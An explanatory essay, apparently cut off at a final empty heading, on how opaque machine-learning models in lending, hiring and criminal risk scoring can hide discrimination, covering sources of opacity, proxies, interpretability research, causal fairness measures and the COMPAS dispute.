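# How opaque AI models hide discrimination, and how well interpretability tools detect it

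## What opacity is and how it can hide discrimination

Banks, employers, insurers and hospitals use machine-learning models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, an interview, a policy or a treatment. Machine learning is a way of building decision rules from examples. A program adjusts numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a record of past cases, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The finished model takes facts about a person as inputs and returns a score or a decision. A model is opaque to anyone who cannot follow how it gets from the inputs to the decision.

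The law in many countries forbids organisations from treating people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion, which lawyers call protected attributes. An opaque model can give one group worse outcomes while neither the applicants nor the organisation that runs it can explain how. Researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn about how the model produces these outcomes, and with what tools.

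### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the complexity of the model. Selbst and Barocas extended that list in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), which shows how little the sources have in common.

Secrecy can cover a model's existence or only its workings. Many consumers don't know that certain scoring systems rate them, often because the scoring companies sell to other businesses and never deal with the public. When people do know about a model, its owner may withhold the details as a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the rule. Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle, since most of a bank's customers would not understand its source code even if the bank published it. Selbst and Barocas point out that neither problem is unique to machine learning;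 a bank manager can also keep a rule of thumb secret.

Some models are too complex for an expert to understand even after full disclosure. Selbst and Barocas call this inscrutability, a word they reserve for rules "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". The same model may be opaque to an applicant because the bank will not describe it, to a regulator because its staff cannot read code, and to its own builders because it is too big to understand.

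*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes two things that experts may fail to understand about a complex model. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters. It arises because learning is sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order of the examples. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the finished model gives a particular output for a particular input. The paper attributes this to the model's size, since a model may have millions of parameters and human short-term memory holds only a few items.

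A model can easily have one kind of opacity without the other. For example, a lending rule might have only two parameters, an approval rate for each of two postcodes. Anyone can follow this rule, so it has no inference opacity, but the rates don't show which past loans raised or lowered them.

### Bias, disparity and discrimination

*Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2021), an interdisciplinary survey, defines bias as a deviation from a standard and notes that a model needs some bias to tell cases apart. Discrimination is a narrower term for unfair or unequal treatment of a person or group based on a protected attribute. Whether a bias amounts to discrimination depends on the setting. In the survey's example, a hiring model that favours young applicants discriminates only if nothing about the job justifies the preference.

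A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute without being one itself. For example, residential area is often a proxy for ethnicity.

The law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination is using a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. These European terms correspond closely, but not exactly, to disparate treatment and disparate impact in American law.

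Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from two groups, A and B. It approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a disparity of 20 percentage points. Three quite different models could have made these decisions.

| | What the model uses | Its rule | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Group membership | Approve 60% of A and 40% of B | 60% | 40% |
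| Model 2 | Postcode | Approve 68% in postcode 1 and 28% in postcode 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Model 3 | Income | Approve 68% of high earners and 28% of low earners | 60% | 40% |

The figures for Model 2 depend on where people live. The model approves 68% of applicants in postcode 1 and 28% of those elsewhere. Since 80% of group A live in postcode 1, the group's average approval rate is 60% (0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 28%). Only 30% of group B live there, so its average is 40%. The calculation for Model 3 is the same, because high and low incomes happen to be split between the groups in the same proportions as the postcodes.

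Statistical tests of discrimination cannot distinguish between these three models. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* describes two tests that American courts and agencies have used. Under the four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted for hiring in 1978, a selection rate for the protected group below four-fifths of the other group's rate counts as initial evidence of adverse impact. Here the approval rates are 40% and 60%, a ratio of two-thirds, so all three models would fail. Under the Castaneda rule, a model fails if the number of people selected from the protected group is more than three standard deviations below the number expected from random selection. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the lender approves 1,000 people, and random selection would include about 500 from group B, with a standard deviation of about 16. The actual number is 400, so all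 three models also fail this test, by the same margin.

The lender's legal position still differs in each case. Model 1 discriminates directly. Model 2 relies on a proxy, and the lender's position depends largely on why it chose that proxy. A lender that picked postcode to keep group B out has discriminated on purpose, while one that picked it because it predicted repayment has to defend it as a neutral rule with unequal effects. Model 3 also has unequal effects, but its owner starts with a much better defence, since income obviously affects whether someone can repay.

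### The upstream pathway and the internal pathway

For Models 2 and 3, the 20-point gap between the groups is 40 points multiplied by 50%. The 40 points are the difference between the model's rates for the two postcodes (or income bands), 68% and 28%. The 50% is the difference between the shares of each group in the favoured postcode (or income band), 80% and 30%.

The 40 points describe how the model turns its inputs into a decision, which can be called the internal pathway. The 50 points are a fact about the world and belong to the upstream pathway, through which group membership affects the model's inputs or the past decisions it learns from. If 55% of each group lived in postcode 1, the same model would approve 50% of each group and the disparity would disappear.

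Opening the model reveals only the internal pathway. An inspector who reads the parameters of Model 2 finds the numbers 68 and 28. The parameters don't show that group A is concentrated in postcode 1, or whether house prices, family ties or decades of housing discrimination put it there. Models 2 and 3 are the same mathematical function, which takes an input with two values and returns 68% for one and 28% for the other. Without the column names from the data, an engineer could not tell from the parameters which model uses postcode and which uses income.

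The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, quoted by The Next Web (2020), says that explaining a model means understanding how the model works, not "how the world works". Selbst and Barocas make the same point from a legal perspective. Besides inscrutable models, they describe nonintuitive ones, whose rules are easy to read but rest on statistical relationships that nobody can explain. They cite an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. The rule would be clear, but studying it more closely would not explain why it worked. Selbst and Barocas conclude that one has to examine how people developed the model, as well as the model itself.

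Discrimination can also enter upstream through the training labels, the past outcomes that a model learns to reproduce. A decision process with no bias of its own can then still give discriminatory results. The 28% for postcode 2 might reflect a true record of missed payments, or it might reflect past decisions by loan officers who turned down people from postcode 2 out of prejudice. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* classifies this as bias in training, separate from bias in modelling (choices the builders make) and bias in usage (applying a model to a population or purpose it does not suit).

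Opacity hides how a disparity arises much more thoroughly than it hides the disparity itself. Hatherley and colleagues list an "antidiscrimination problem", which they take from Maya Krishnan, among the ethical problems of opaque models. On this account, clinicians who cannot understand a system's reasoning cannot detect whether algorithmic bias has compromised its output. That overstates the problem, because a clerk with a list of decisions and a record of each applicant's group could find the lender's 20-point gap in an afternoon without examining the model. The clerk could not find out whether Model 1, Model 2 or Model 3 was responsible.

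The claim that opacity hides causal routes of discrimination is sometimes credited to "Belkacemi et al. (2021)", but no work on discrimination turns up under that name and year. *Chasing collective variables using autoencoders and biased trajectories* (Belkacemi, Gkeka and colleagues, 2021) does turn up, but it is about molecular simulation, and "biased" refers to a sampling method. The claim therefore needs other support.

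Even the disparity can go unnoticed if nobody has the records. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* reports that outside auditors commonly lack the training data, which privacy rules protect; the source code, which companies treat as an asset; and knowledge of where and how the organisation will use the model.

### Why complexity hides the internal pathway

Anyone can read the internal pathway of a model with two parameters. As a modest test of whether a person understands a model, Selbst and Barocas suggest asking whether that person can work out in their head what it will do with a given input. They name four mathematical properties that affect the answer. In a linear model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. In a monotonic model, the output always moves in the same direction as an input increases. In a continuous model, it never jumps. The fourth property, dimensionality,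 is the number of variables. If the chance of approval rises steadily with income, a person can predict the rest from a few examples. But if it rises, dips, rises again and jumps at some arbitrary salary, they have to check every salary, and repeat those checks for each value of every other input.

Interactions between inputs make this much worse. Suppose that, in a variant of Model 2, the lender drops postcode and keeps two inputs that look harmless: whether the applicant's phone contract is monthly or prepaid, and whether the application arrived by day or by night. In each group, half the applicants have a monthly contract and half apply by day, so neither input alone carries any information about group membership. But 80% of group A and 30% of group B fall into one of two combinations, "monthly and day" or "prepaid and night", split equally between them. A model that approves 68% of people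 in those combinations and 28% of everyone else reproduces the original gap exactly. An auditor who checks the inputs one at a time will find no proxy, and will find the same 50% approval rate for monthly and prepaid customers and for day and night applicants. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to check.

Redundant inputs can also make a model's parameters misleading. Suppose that everyone in postcode 1, and nobody else, has a certain telephone area code. One model could add 40 points to the chance of approval for the postcode and nothing for the area code, another could add 20 for each, and a third could add 70 for the postcode and subtract 30 for the area code. All three make identical decisions about every applicant, but someone who read the third model's parameters would conclude that the area code counts against people in postcode 1. Redundancy also explains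 why deleting a suspect input often achieves little. If developers remove the postcode and retrain the model, the area code can pick up all 40 points. Experiments on how models recover group membership confirm that the same applies to deleting the protected attribute itself.

In all these cases the inputs at least have names. Selbst and Barocas observe that this is usual in credit, where experts construct inputs such as length of employment by hand. A neural network, the kind of model behind systems that read text and images, consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer. These internal numbers, called activations, differ from the credit inputs in that nobody assigns them a meaning. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," write Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey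 of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings.

Researchers have long known that networks can spread a concept over many neurons, and that a single neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and only two dimensions. The colours can be represented by three directions spaced evenly around a circle, but a reading on either axis alone then mixes colours together. The arrangement works as long as few concepts are active at once. If a network stores sex or ethnicity this way, there is no single neuron for an auditor to examine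 or switch off, such as one that becomes active when an application letter suggests that its writer is a woman.

Researchers dispute how often this happens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Two neurons are enough to represent two concepts separately, but a network may represent one concept by raising both neurons' activations and the other by raising one activation and lowering the other. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons.

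Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its best-known evidence, which came from an image model called InceptionV1. Researchers had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises a companion result from Goodfire on language models, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one common design raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The same commentary notes that nobody outside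 the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, the scattering of concepts is a smaller obstacle than most researchers supposed, but the interactions and the redundancy would remain. Knowing what each of a billion neurons responds to is not enough to identify which of them led the model to reject a particular applicant. Discrimination could also depend on the few neurons that researchers can't interpret.

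The laboratories with the best access to large models have changed their interpretability goals. Anthropic's team historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that it has moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Auditors of lending models are therefore unlikely to get a complete account of a model's mechanism from these teams soon.

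### Kroll's argument that inscrutability is a choice

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error, because the complaint should be directed at the people who built and deployed the system. Someone decided that the system was fit for a purpose, and others can ask for that person's reasons. In a footnote, Kroll responds to Burrell's point about complexity by arguing that complexity is also a choice, and that aviation has many complex systems with robust safety guarantees.

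Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without tracing its mechanism. One is to study its design, including what its builders wanted, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The other is to study its behaviour by measuring inputs, outputs and consequences. In Kroll's view, a lender that has done neither, and has simply applied a learning program to whatever data was available, has committed malpractice. Kroll is also sceptical of explanations of individual decisions, because they can sound plausible even when the decision is wrong and do not address how groups fare.

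In credit, for example, a model might well learn that the quality of a borrower's clothing correlates with income, and therefore with repayment. But wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll holds that a proper review should reject a model built on them. The same standard would count heavily against the lender's use of postcode in Model 2, but would probably allow the use of income in Model 3.

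This is convincing as an argument about responsibility, because secrecy is a choice and so is much of the complexity that people call unavoidable. A lender could use fewer than a hundred inputs, record why it chose them, and calculate approval rates for each group.

Kroll's argument is weaker as an argument about knowledge. Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand and that audits can never guarantee to uncover them. The comparison with aviation works best for properties that engineers can state in advance and then test, such as "Approval rates must not differ by more than five points." "Group membership must not affect approval except through ability to repay" is much harder to test, because much of the necessary information concerns the housing and labour markets, which the lender did not design. Reviewers also cannot reject a proxy that nobody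 has noticed. Under Kroll's review, they would immediately reject a model that based its decisions on clothing, but they might well approve the model that combines phone contracts with the hour of application if they examined each input separately.

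## What causal theory says can be learned from decisions alone

An auditor who cannot open the lender's model may still get records of each applicant's group, postcode, income and outcome. Causal theory sets out when such records are enough to work out how a disparity arose. Usually the auditor must also make assumptions about the world outside the model, such as why members of group B live where they do. Two sensible sets of assumptions can lead to entirely different explanations of the same 20-point gap.

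### Causal diagrams

The usual teaching example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) recount that the six largest departments together admitted 44% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. Yet four of the six admitted a higher share of women than of men. Women had applied in greater numbers to the departments that rejected most applicants.

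A causal diagram of this case has points for gender, department and admission. One arrow runs from gender to department, because gender may influence where people apply, and another runs from department to admission. A third arrow, directly from gender to admission, would represent staff favouring one gender.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, define the arrows through a structural causal model, which is a set of functions, one for each variable, together with background factors that vary from person to person. An arrow from gender to admission means that the function for admission may depend on gender, though it need not. Leaving the arrow out is a stronger assumption because it rules out that dependence. A dashed, two-headed arrow links variables that share an unrecorded cause.

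Two hypothetical universities show the same ambiguity as the lender's three models. At both, men are 14 percentage points more likely than women to be admitted. The first university doesn't consider gender, but men there are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, whose admission rates are 70 points higher, and this produces the gap (20% of 70 is 14). The second ignores the department and gives men a 14-point advantage. Comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department would distinguish the two universities, if nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and admission.

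Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template called the standard fairness model, which spares analysts from drawing every arrow in a causal diagram. It has a protected attribute, an outcome, and two kinds of variable that can connect them. The attribute may influence mediators, such as education, which then affect the outcome. Confounders also affect the outcome, but the attribute doesn't influence them. They are correlated with it because they share a common cause. Analysts can leave out the arrows among the mediators and among the confounders, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these make no difference to the effects on groups. The template does assume that there are no other hidden common causes.

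### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

In 2018, Zhang and Bareinboim defined three counterfactual effects that correspond to these routes. Each concerns what would have happened to people if something about them had been different.

For the lender, let Y(A) be the decision that an applicant would get if they belonged to group A. Let W(B) be the values that the applicant's mediators would take if they belonged to group B. P(Y(A) | B) is then the approval rate that the actual members of group B would have had if they had belonged to group A. Following Plečko and Bareinboim's version of the formulas:

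- Direct effect = P(Y(A, W(B)) | B) − P(Y(B) | B)
- Indirect effect = P(Y(A, W(B)) | B) − P(Y(A) | B)
- Spurious effect = P(Y(A) | B) − P(Y(A) | A)

The disparity, which is group A's approval rate minus group B's, equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect minus the spurious effect. The indirect and spurious effects are subtracted because the formulas measure them in the opposite direction, from A to B. Other versions have different signs, so anyone comparing published figures needs to check which version they come from. For example, *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains a version in which the disparity is the spurious part, plus the advantage that a group lost through indirect discrimination, minus the advantage it would have gained without direct discrimination.

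The sum is easier to follow as a sequence of four approval rates. The first is group B's actual rate. The second is the rate group B would get if the model treated its members as belonging to A and nothing else changed. The third is the rate group B would get if the mediators changed too. The fourth is group A's actual rate. The differences between successive rates are the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the gap, respectively.

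| | Group B, actual | B treated as A, mediators unchanged | B treated as A, mediators changed | Group A, actual | Direct, indirect and spurious parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20, 0, 0 |
| Model 2, if group influences postcode | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 0, 20, 0 |
| Model 2, if both have a common cause | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0, 0, 20 |
| Model 2, if both explanations are partly true | 40% | 40% | 48% | 60% | 0, 8, 12 |

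Model 1 uses only group membership, so its whole gap is direct. Model 2 doesn't use group membership, so none of its gap is direct. If landlords turn away members of group B, group membership influences where people live, so postcode is a mediator and Model 2's whole gap is indirect. If instead a family's place of origin determines both its group and its neighbourhood, postcode is a confounder and the whole gap is spurious. The last row combines the two explanations: 50% of group B's members would have lived in postcode 1 if they had belonged to group A, compared with 30% in reality, and the lender would have approved 48% of them.

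The last three rows describe the same model and the same records, so the auditor has to use evidence about housing to decide between them. This is hard because researchers do not treat addresses consistently. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as a typical confounder, and Regoli and colleagues treat neighbourhood the same way in an example about same-day delivery in Boston. But someone who studies discrimination by landlords would surely draw an arrow from race to zip code.

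The direct effect also depends on which variables the auditor has recorded. If the records for Model 2 left out postcode, the diagram would contain only group and decision, and the whole 20 points would appear direct. Calling an effect "direct" therefore means only that it passes through no other variable in the diagram, not that the model used group membership.

A direct effect of zero can also be misleading. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a start-up that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. Averaged over everyone, the direct effect of gender is zero, although the company uses gender in every decision. Averaged over women only, the effect is less than four points, because slightly more of the women are young than old. The full 20 points appear only when the effect is calculated separately for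 each age group.

### When records determine an effect

An effect is identifiable if only one value for it is consistent with the records and the auditor's assumptions. More precisely, any two structural causal models that satisfy the assumptions and would generate the same records must imply the same value for the effect. Collecting more records does not help when an effect is not identifiable, because it only gives a more exact description of a pattern that several explanations fit.

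Under the standard fairness model, the direct, indirect and spurious effects on a whole group are identifiable, but effects on one individual generally are not, because nobody observes the decision that the same person would have got as a member of the other group. Even if the auditor's causal diagram is correct, a rejected applicant generally cannot learn from the records whether they would have got the loan if they had belonged to the other group.

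Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, give an example of what a common cause can hide. A school system uses a program to decide which teachers to fire, and critics suspect it of penalising teachers whose classes started the year at a low level. These are the firing rates.

| | Class started low | Class started high |
|---|---|---|
| School in a low-income area | 1% | 2% |
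| School in a high-income area | 25% | 6.75% |
| All schools | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The overall rates are both 5.8%, so a simple comparison finds no disparity. But 80% of classes in high-income areas started high and 80% of those in low-income areas started low, so few teachers were exposed to the 25% rate. The program would fire 13% of teachers if every class started low and about 4.4% if every class started high. An auditor can calculate these figures because the records include the school's location. Without that column, the auditor would have only the two overall rates and would probably clear the program.

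Records that omit a common cause may still limit the possible answers. Suppose the auditor knows that Model 2 uses only postcode, but suspects that group membership influences postcode and that the two also share a hidden cause. The auditor can't tell from the records how many members of group B would have lived in postcode 1 if they had belonged to group A. It could be none, all or any number in between, so their approval rate would have been between 28% and 68%. The indirect part of the gap is therefore between −12 and 28 points, and the spurious part is the rest of the 20-point gap. If the auditor assumes that belonging to group A never makes anyone less likely to live in postcode 1, the lower limit rises from −12 to 0, but the indirect part could still be zero or larger than the whole gap.

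### What submitting test applications adds

Even the internal pathway can be impossible to work out from records. Suppose every past applicant from postcode 1 had a high income and every past applicant from postcode 2 had a low one. Each applicant would then have had the same chance of approval under Model 2, which uses postcode, as under Model 3, which uses income. No statistical method can tell the two models apart using only these records, however many applicants there were.

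One altered application can distinguish Model 2 from Model 3. If the auditor submits a form with postcode 1 and a low income, Model 2 returns 68% and Model 3 returns 28%. If the system gives only a yes or a no, the auditor has to submit more forms, but 100 of them would produce about 68 approvals from Model 2 and about 28 from Model 3. The test works because the auditor creates a combination of inputs that had never occurred in practice.

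*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proves that criteria based only on observed data cannot determine whether a protected attribute influences a prediction directly, apart from its influence through variables that analysts consider legitimate. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) goes further, stating that nobody can confirm the absence of a direct effect without access to the model's inner workings, because each person's decision is recorded for only one group. If the model takes group membership as an input, such access isn't always necessary. An auditor who can submit the same application twice, changing only the group, can measure the direct effect on that application without opening the model. Ruling out a direct effect on every possible application is harder, since a model might use group membership only for rare combinations of the other inputs.

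Test applications provide no information about the upstream pathway, so no number of queries to Model 2 would tell an auditor whether its gap was indirect or spurious.

### Bounds on the effects in COMPAS scores

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a way to calculate ranges for these effects when hidden causes prevent a single answer. It applies the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending and that the news organisation ProPublica accused of racial bias in 2016.

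In this method, a program first searches for causal diagrams consistent with the statistical relationships in the data. The researchers discard diagrams that conflict with background knowledge, such as any in which a criminal charge influences a defendant's age. For each remaining diagram, a second program generates thousands of complete causal models that reproduce the records but have different hidden causes and functions. It calculates the effect in each model and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

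Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of states is enough to represent any hidden cause, even though hidden causes could take infinitely many forms. With four recorded yes-or-no variables, for example, each hidden cause needs at most 17 states. In a test on 50,000 simulated cases, where the researchers knew the true direct, indirect and spurious effects, the intervals contained all three.

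Each variable in the real data was reduced to two values. Race was African-American or not, age was under or over 30, and a score above 5 out of 10 counted as high. African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The 95% interval for the spurious effect was 23.5 to 27.7 points, and the direct and indirect effects were both exactly zero.

Those zeros follow from the diagram rather than from estimation, because it contains no path of arrows from race to the score, either directly or through the defendant's record. The diagram links race to the other variables only through hidden common causes, which the researchers allowed wherever the search left room for them. The narrow interval therefore depends on assuming that race has no influence on a defendant's criminal record. Yet Rho and colleagues introduce their method with a diagram in which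 race does affect prior records, because a biased judge may treat the same act more strictly. Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram for COMPAS also treats prior offences and charge severity as possible consequences of race. If those arrows are added, some or all of the 25 points could be indirect.

The spurious effect compares different people, whose backgrounds differ for reasons that also relate to race. The paper instead describes it as what would happen if a defendant's race changed, but under the paper's own diagram, changing someone's race would not change their score.

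The results for age are much less clear, and are weak evidence even about the direction of the effect. Older defendants were 20.2 points less likely to get a high score. Rho and colleagues report a direct effect between −23.5 and +0.1 points for a change from under 30 to over 30. In the reverse comparison in their results table, defendants over 30 would have been 3.3 to 45.1 points more likely to get a high score if their age had counted as under 30. Both ranges suggest that being older directly lowers the score. But when the researchers estimated the same direct path for all defendants, the interval was −0.4 to 9.8 points, mostly in the opposite direction. The interval for the spurious effect of age was more than 40 points wide.

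Rho and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on the diagram and that another search program might have produced a slightly different one. Their method handles uncertainty about hidden causes well, but it handles uncertainty about the arrows only if the analyst uses several diagrams, and they used only one for COMPAS.

### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

The best-known attempt to define a fair model in causal terms is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A model is counterfactually fair if each person would have got the same decision had their protected attribute been different. Changing the attribute can also change the mediators. If belonging to group A would have put an applicant in a different postcode, the comparison uses the decision for that postcode.

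The definition therefore adds the direct and indirect effects and leaves out the spurious one. Model 1 fails, and Model 2 fails if group membership influences where people live but passes if the two only share a common cause. COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race on the diagram that Rho and colleagues used, despite a gap of 25 points. They think this is a reason to examine the spurious effect too, because a scoring program might infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it against African-American defendants.

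Plečko and Bareinboim add that the original definition is ambiguous, because it could apply to each individual or to the average over people with the same recorded characteristics. Nobody can generally check the individual version from records. The average version is easier to check, but it permits unfair decisions as long as they cancel out in the average.

Counterfactual fairness also makes no exception for legitimate reasons. If group membership influences income, Model 3 fails in the same way as Model 2, even though income matters for repayment. Path-specific fairness lets the analyst choose which routes are unacceptable and requires only their effects to be zero. A regulator might forbid the direct route and the route through postcode but allow the route through income.

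That leaves open how large a gap the permitted route may produce. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose that it should match the gap that route produces in the real outcome. Suppose Model 3's percentages are predictions of repayment, and differences in income make members of group A 12 points more likely to repay. A 20-point gap through income would then be 8 points too large. This limit seems sensible, because a lender could otherwise exaggerate the importance of income and defend the result as a business necessity. Applying it requires repayment records, which lenders don't have for people they turned down.

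Which causal routes to permit is still a moral and legal question. The diagram for Berkeley shows that women's choice of department accounts for the admissions gap. As Regoli and colleagues point out, it doesn't show why women applied to the more competitive departments, or whether the university should have done something about it.

### Whether race or sex can be a cause

All these definitions depend on what would happen if someone's race or sex were different while certain other things stayed the same. Some critics argue that this question makes no sense.

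*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) focuses on modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism that could be altered without disturbing the others. To calculate the direct effect of sex on admission at Berkeley, for example, one imagines everyone applying to the mathematics department and then changes the sex on their forms. This presupposes a "sex-on-its-own", a bodily trait that first exists and then has social consequences.

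Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that many of these supposed consequences are "constitutive" of sex, meaning that they are part of what it means to belong to a sex. In one of their examples, which Regoli and colleagues retell, believing in the resurrection of Christ is part of being Catholic, not a cause or effect of it. If the social position of women is likewise part of being a woman, nobody can vary sex while holding that position fixed. They would replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a social group, and then argue openly about which ways of acting on those features are wrong.

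This matters for the law as well as for statistics. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 US Supreme Court decision that described the Court's test for sex discrimination in employment. Under that test, a court imagines changing one factor and asks whether the employer's decision would have been different. If the critics are right, no court can apply this test to sex or race.

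Mossé and colleagues set out the argument that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination. Its first premise is that direct racial discrimination requires race to have caused the worse treatment. Its second is that race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular. Its third is that the effects of race are not modular, because race is socially constructed.

Most replies replace race with something easier to change. Greiner and Rubin propose the decision-maker's perception of a person's race. Weinberger proposes signals of race, such as a name on a CV. Sen and Wasow divide race into components and count worse treatment caused by any of them as discrimination. These proposals suit automated decisions fairly well, because a model receives a field on a form, a name or a photograph rather than race as a social position. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*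 stresses this distinction between the concept of race and the proxies available to an algorithm.

The same difficulty arises in choosing the signals. An experimenter who replaces a white-sounding name with "Jamal" has to know what employers associate with that name, which depends on the social meaning of race. Regoli and colleagues conclude that modelling the perception of an attribute is as problematic as modelling the attribute itself.

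Mossé and colleagues also find these replies inadequate, but they reject a different assumption, that every variable has to appear in one diagram at one level of detail. In their analogy, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red. The fact that nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its exact shade is no reason to deny that redness causes pecking. The two descriptions are consistent if changing the shade and then translating the result into "red" and "blue" gives the same answer as changing the colour directly.

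On their account, race is a higher-level description of many social and natural features. Changing race means changing some of those features, so one should expect the lack of modularity between race and its components. An analyst has to state which features make up race and which are only caused by it or associated with it, and others can then dispute that list.

This reply is the most convincing, but it gives up some of the precision that causal models seemed to offer. Unlike the bird, which reacts the same way to every shade of red, a lender may react differently to different features associated with a racial group. "Changing race" could therefore mean several changes with different results, and Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing among these changes requires a moral judgement.

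The choice affects the lender too. If living in postcode 2 is part of what it means to belong to group B in that city, Model 2's gap is neither indirect nor spurious, and an auditor could reasonably call it direct even though the model has no input for group membership. The model's measured response to an altered form is the same whether the gap is called direct, indirect or spurious.

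## How bias was found in systems already in use

Investigators of systems already in use can study only the records they obtain through public-records laws, cooperative hospitals or regulators' powers. How far they could trace a disparity has depended largely on those records, and less on the complexity of the model.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It bases the score on the defendant's criminal record and on answers to a questionnaire. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

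ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes the investigation that made COMPAS famous. Through a public-records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters never got the formula behind the scores; Northpointe told them that it included factors such as education and employment, but called the specific calculations proprietary.

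The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and checked which of 7,214 defendants faced a new charge within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

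ProPublica emphasised the first two rows and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe defended the score using the third row, which shows that a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. This property is called calibration.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that both sides could be right. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be calibrated and also make each kind of error equally often in both groups. Suppose that in each group, a score flags 70% of future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. If 500 of 1,000 people in the first group reoffend, the score correctly flags 350 and wrongly flags 233, or 47% of those who don't reoffend. If 400 of 1,000 people in the second group reoffend, it correctly flags 280 and wrongly flags 187,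 or 31% of those who don't reoffend.

In Broward County, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the table reoffended by ProPublica's definition. A gap in wrongful flags was therefore likely even if the formula ignored race and used proxies for it only to the extent that they predicted reoffending. The gap still matters to the people wrongly flagged, but it doesn't show what caused it. The reoffending rates themselves depend on whom the police arrest, so policing may be part of the cause.

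The reporters also compared defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later offending to check whether race played a role in the score. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This was the closest ProPublica came to tracing the disparity to its source, and it depended on a guess about how COMPAS used age.

### The missing age term

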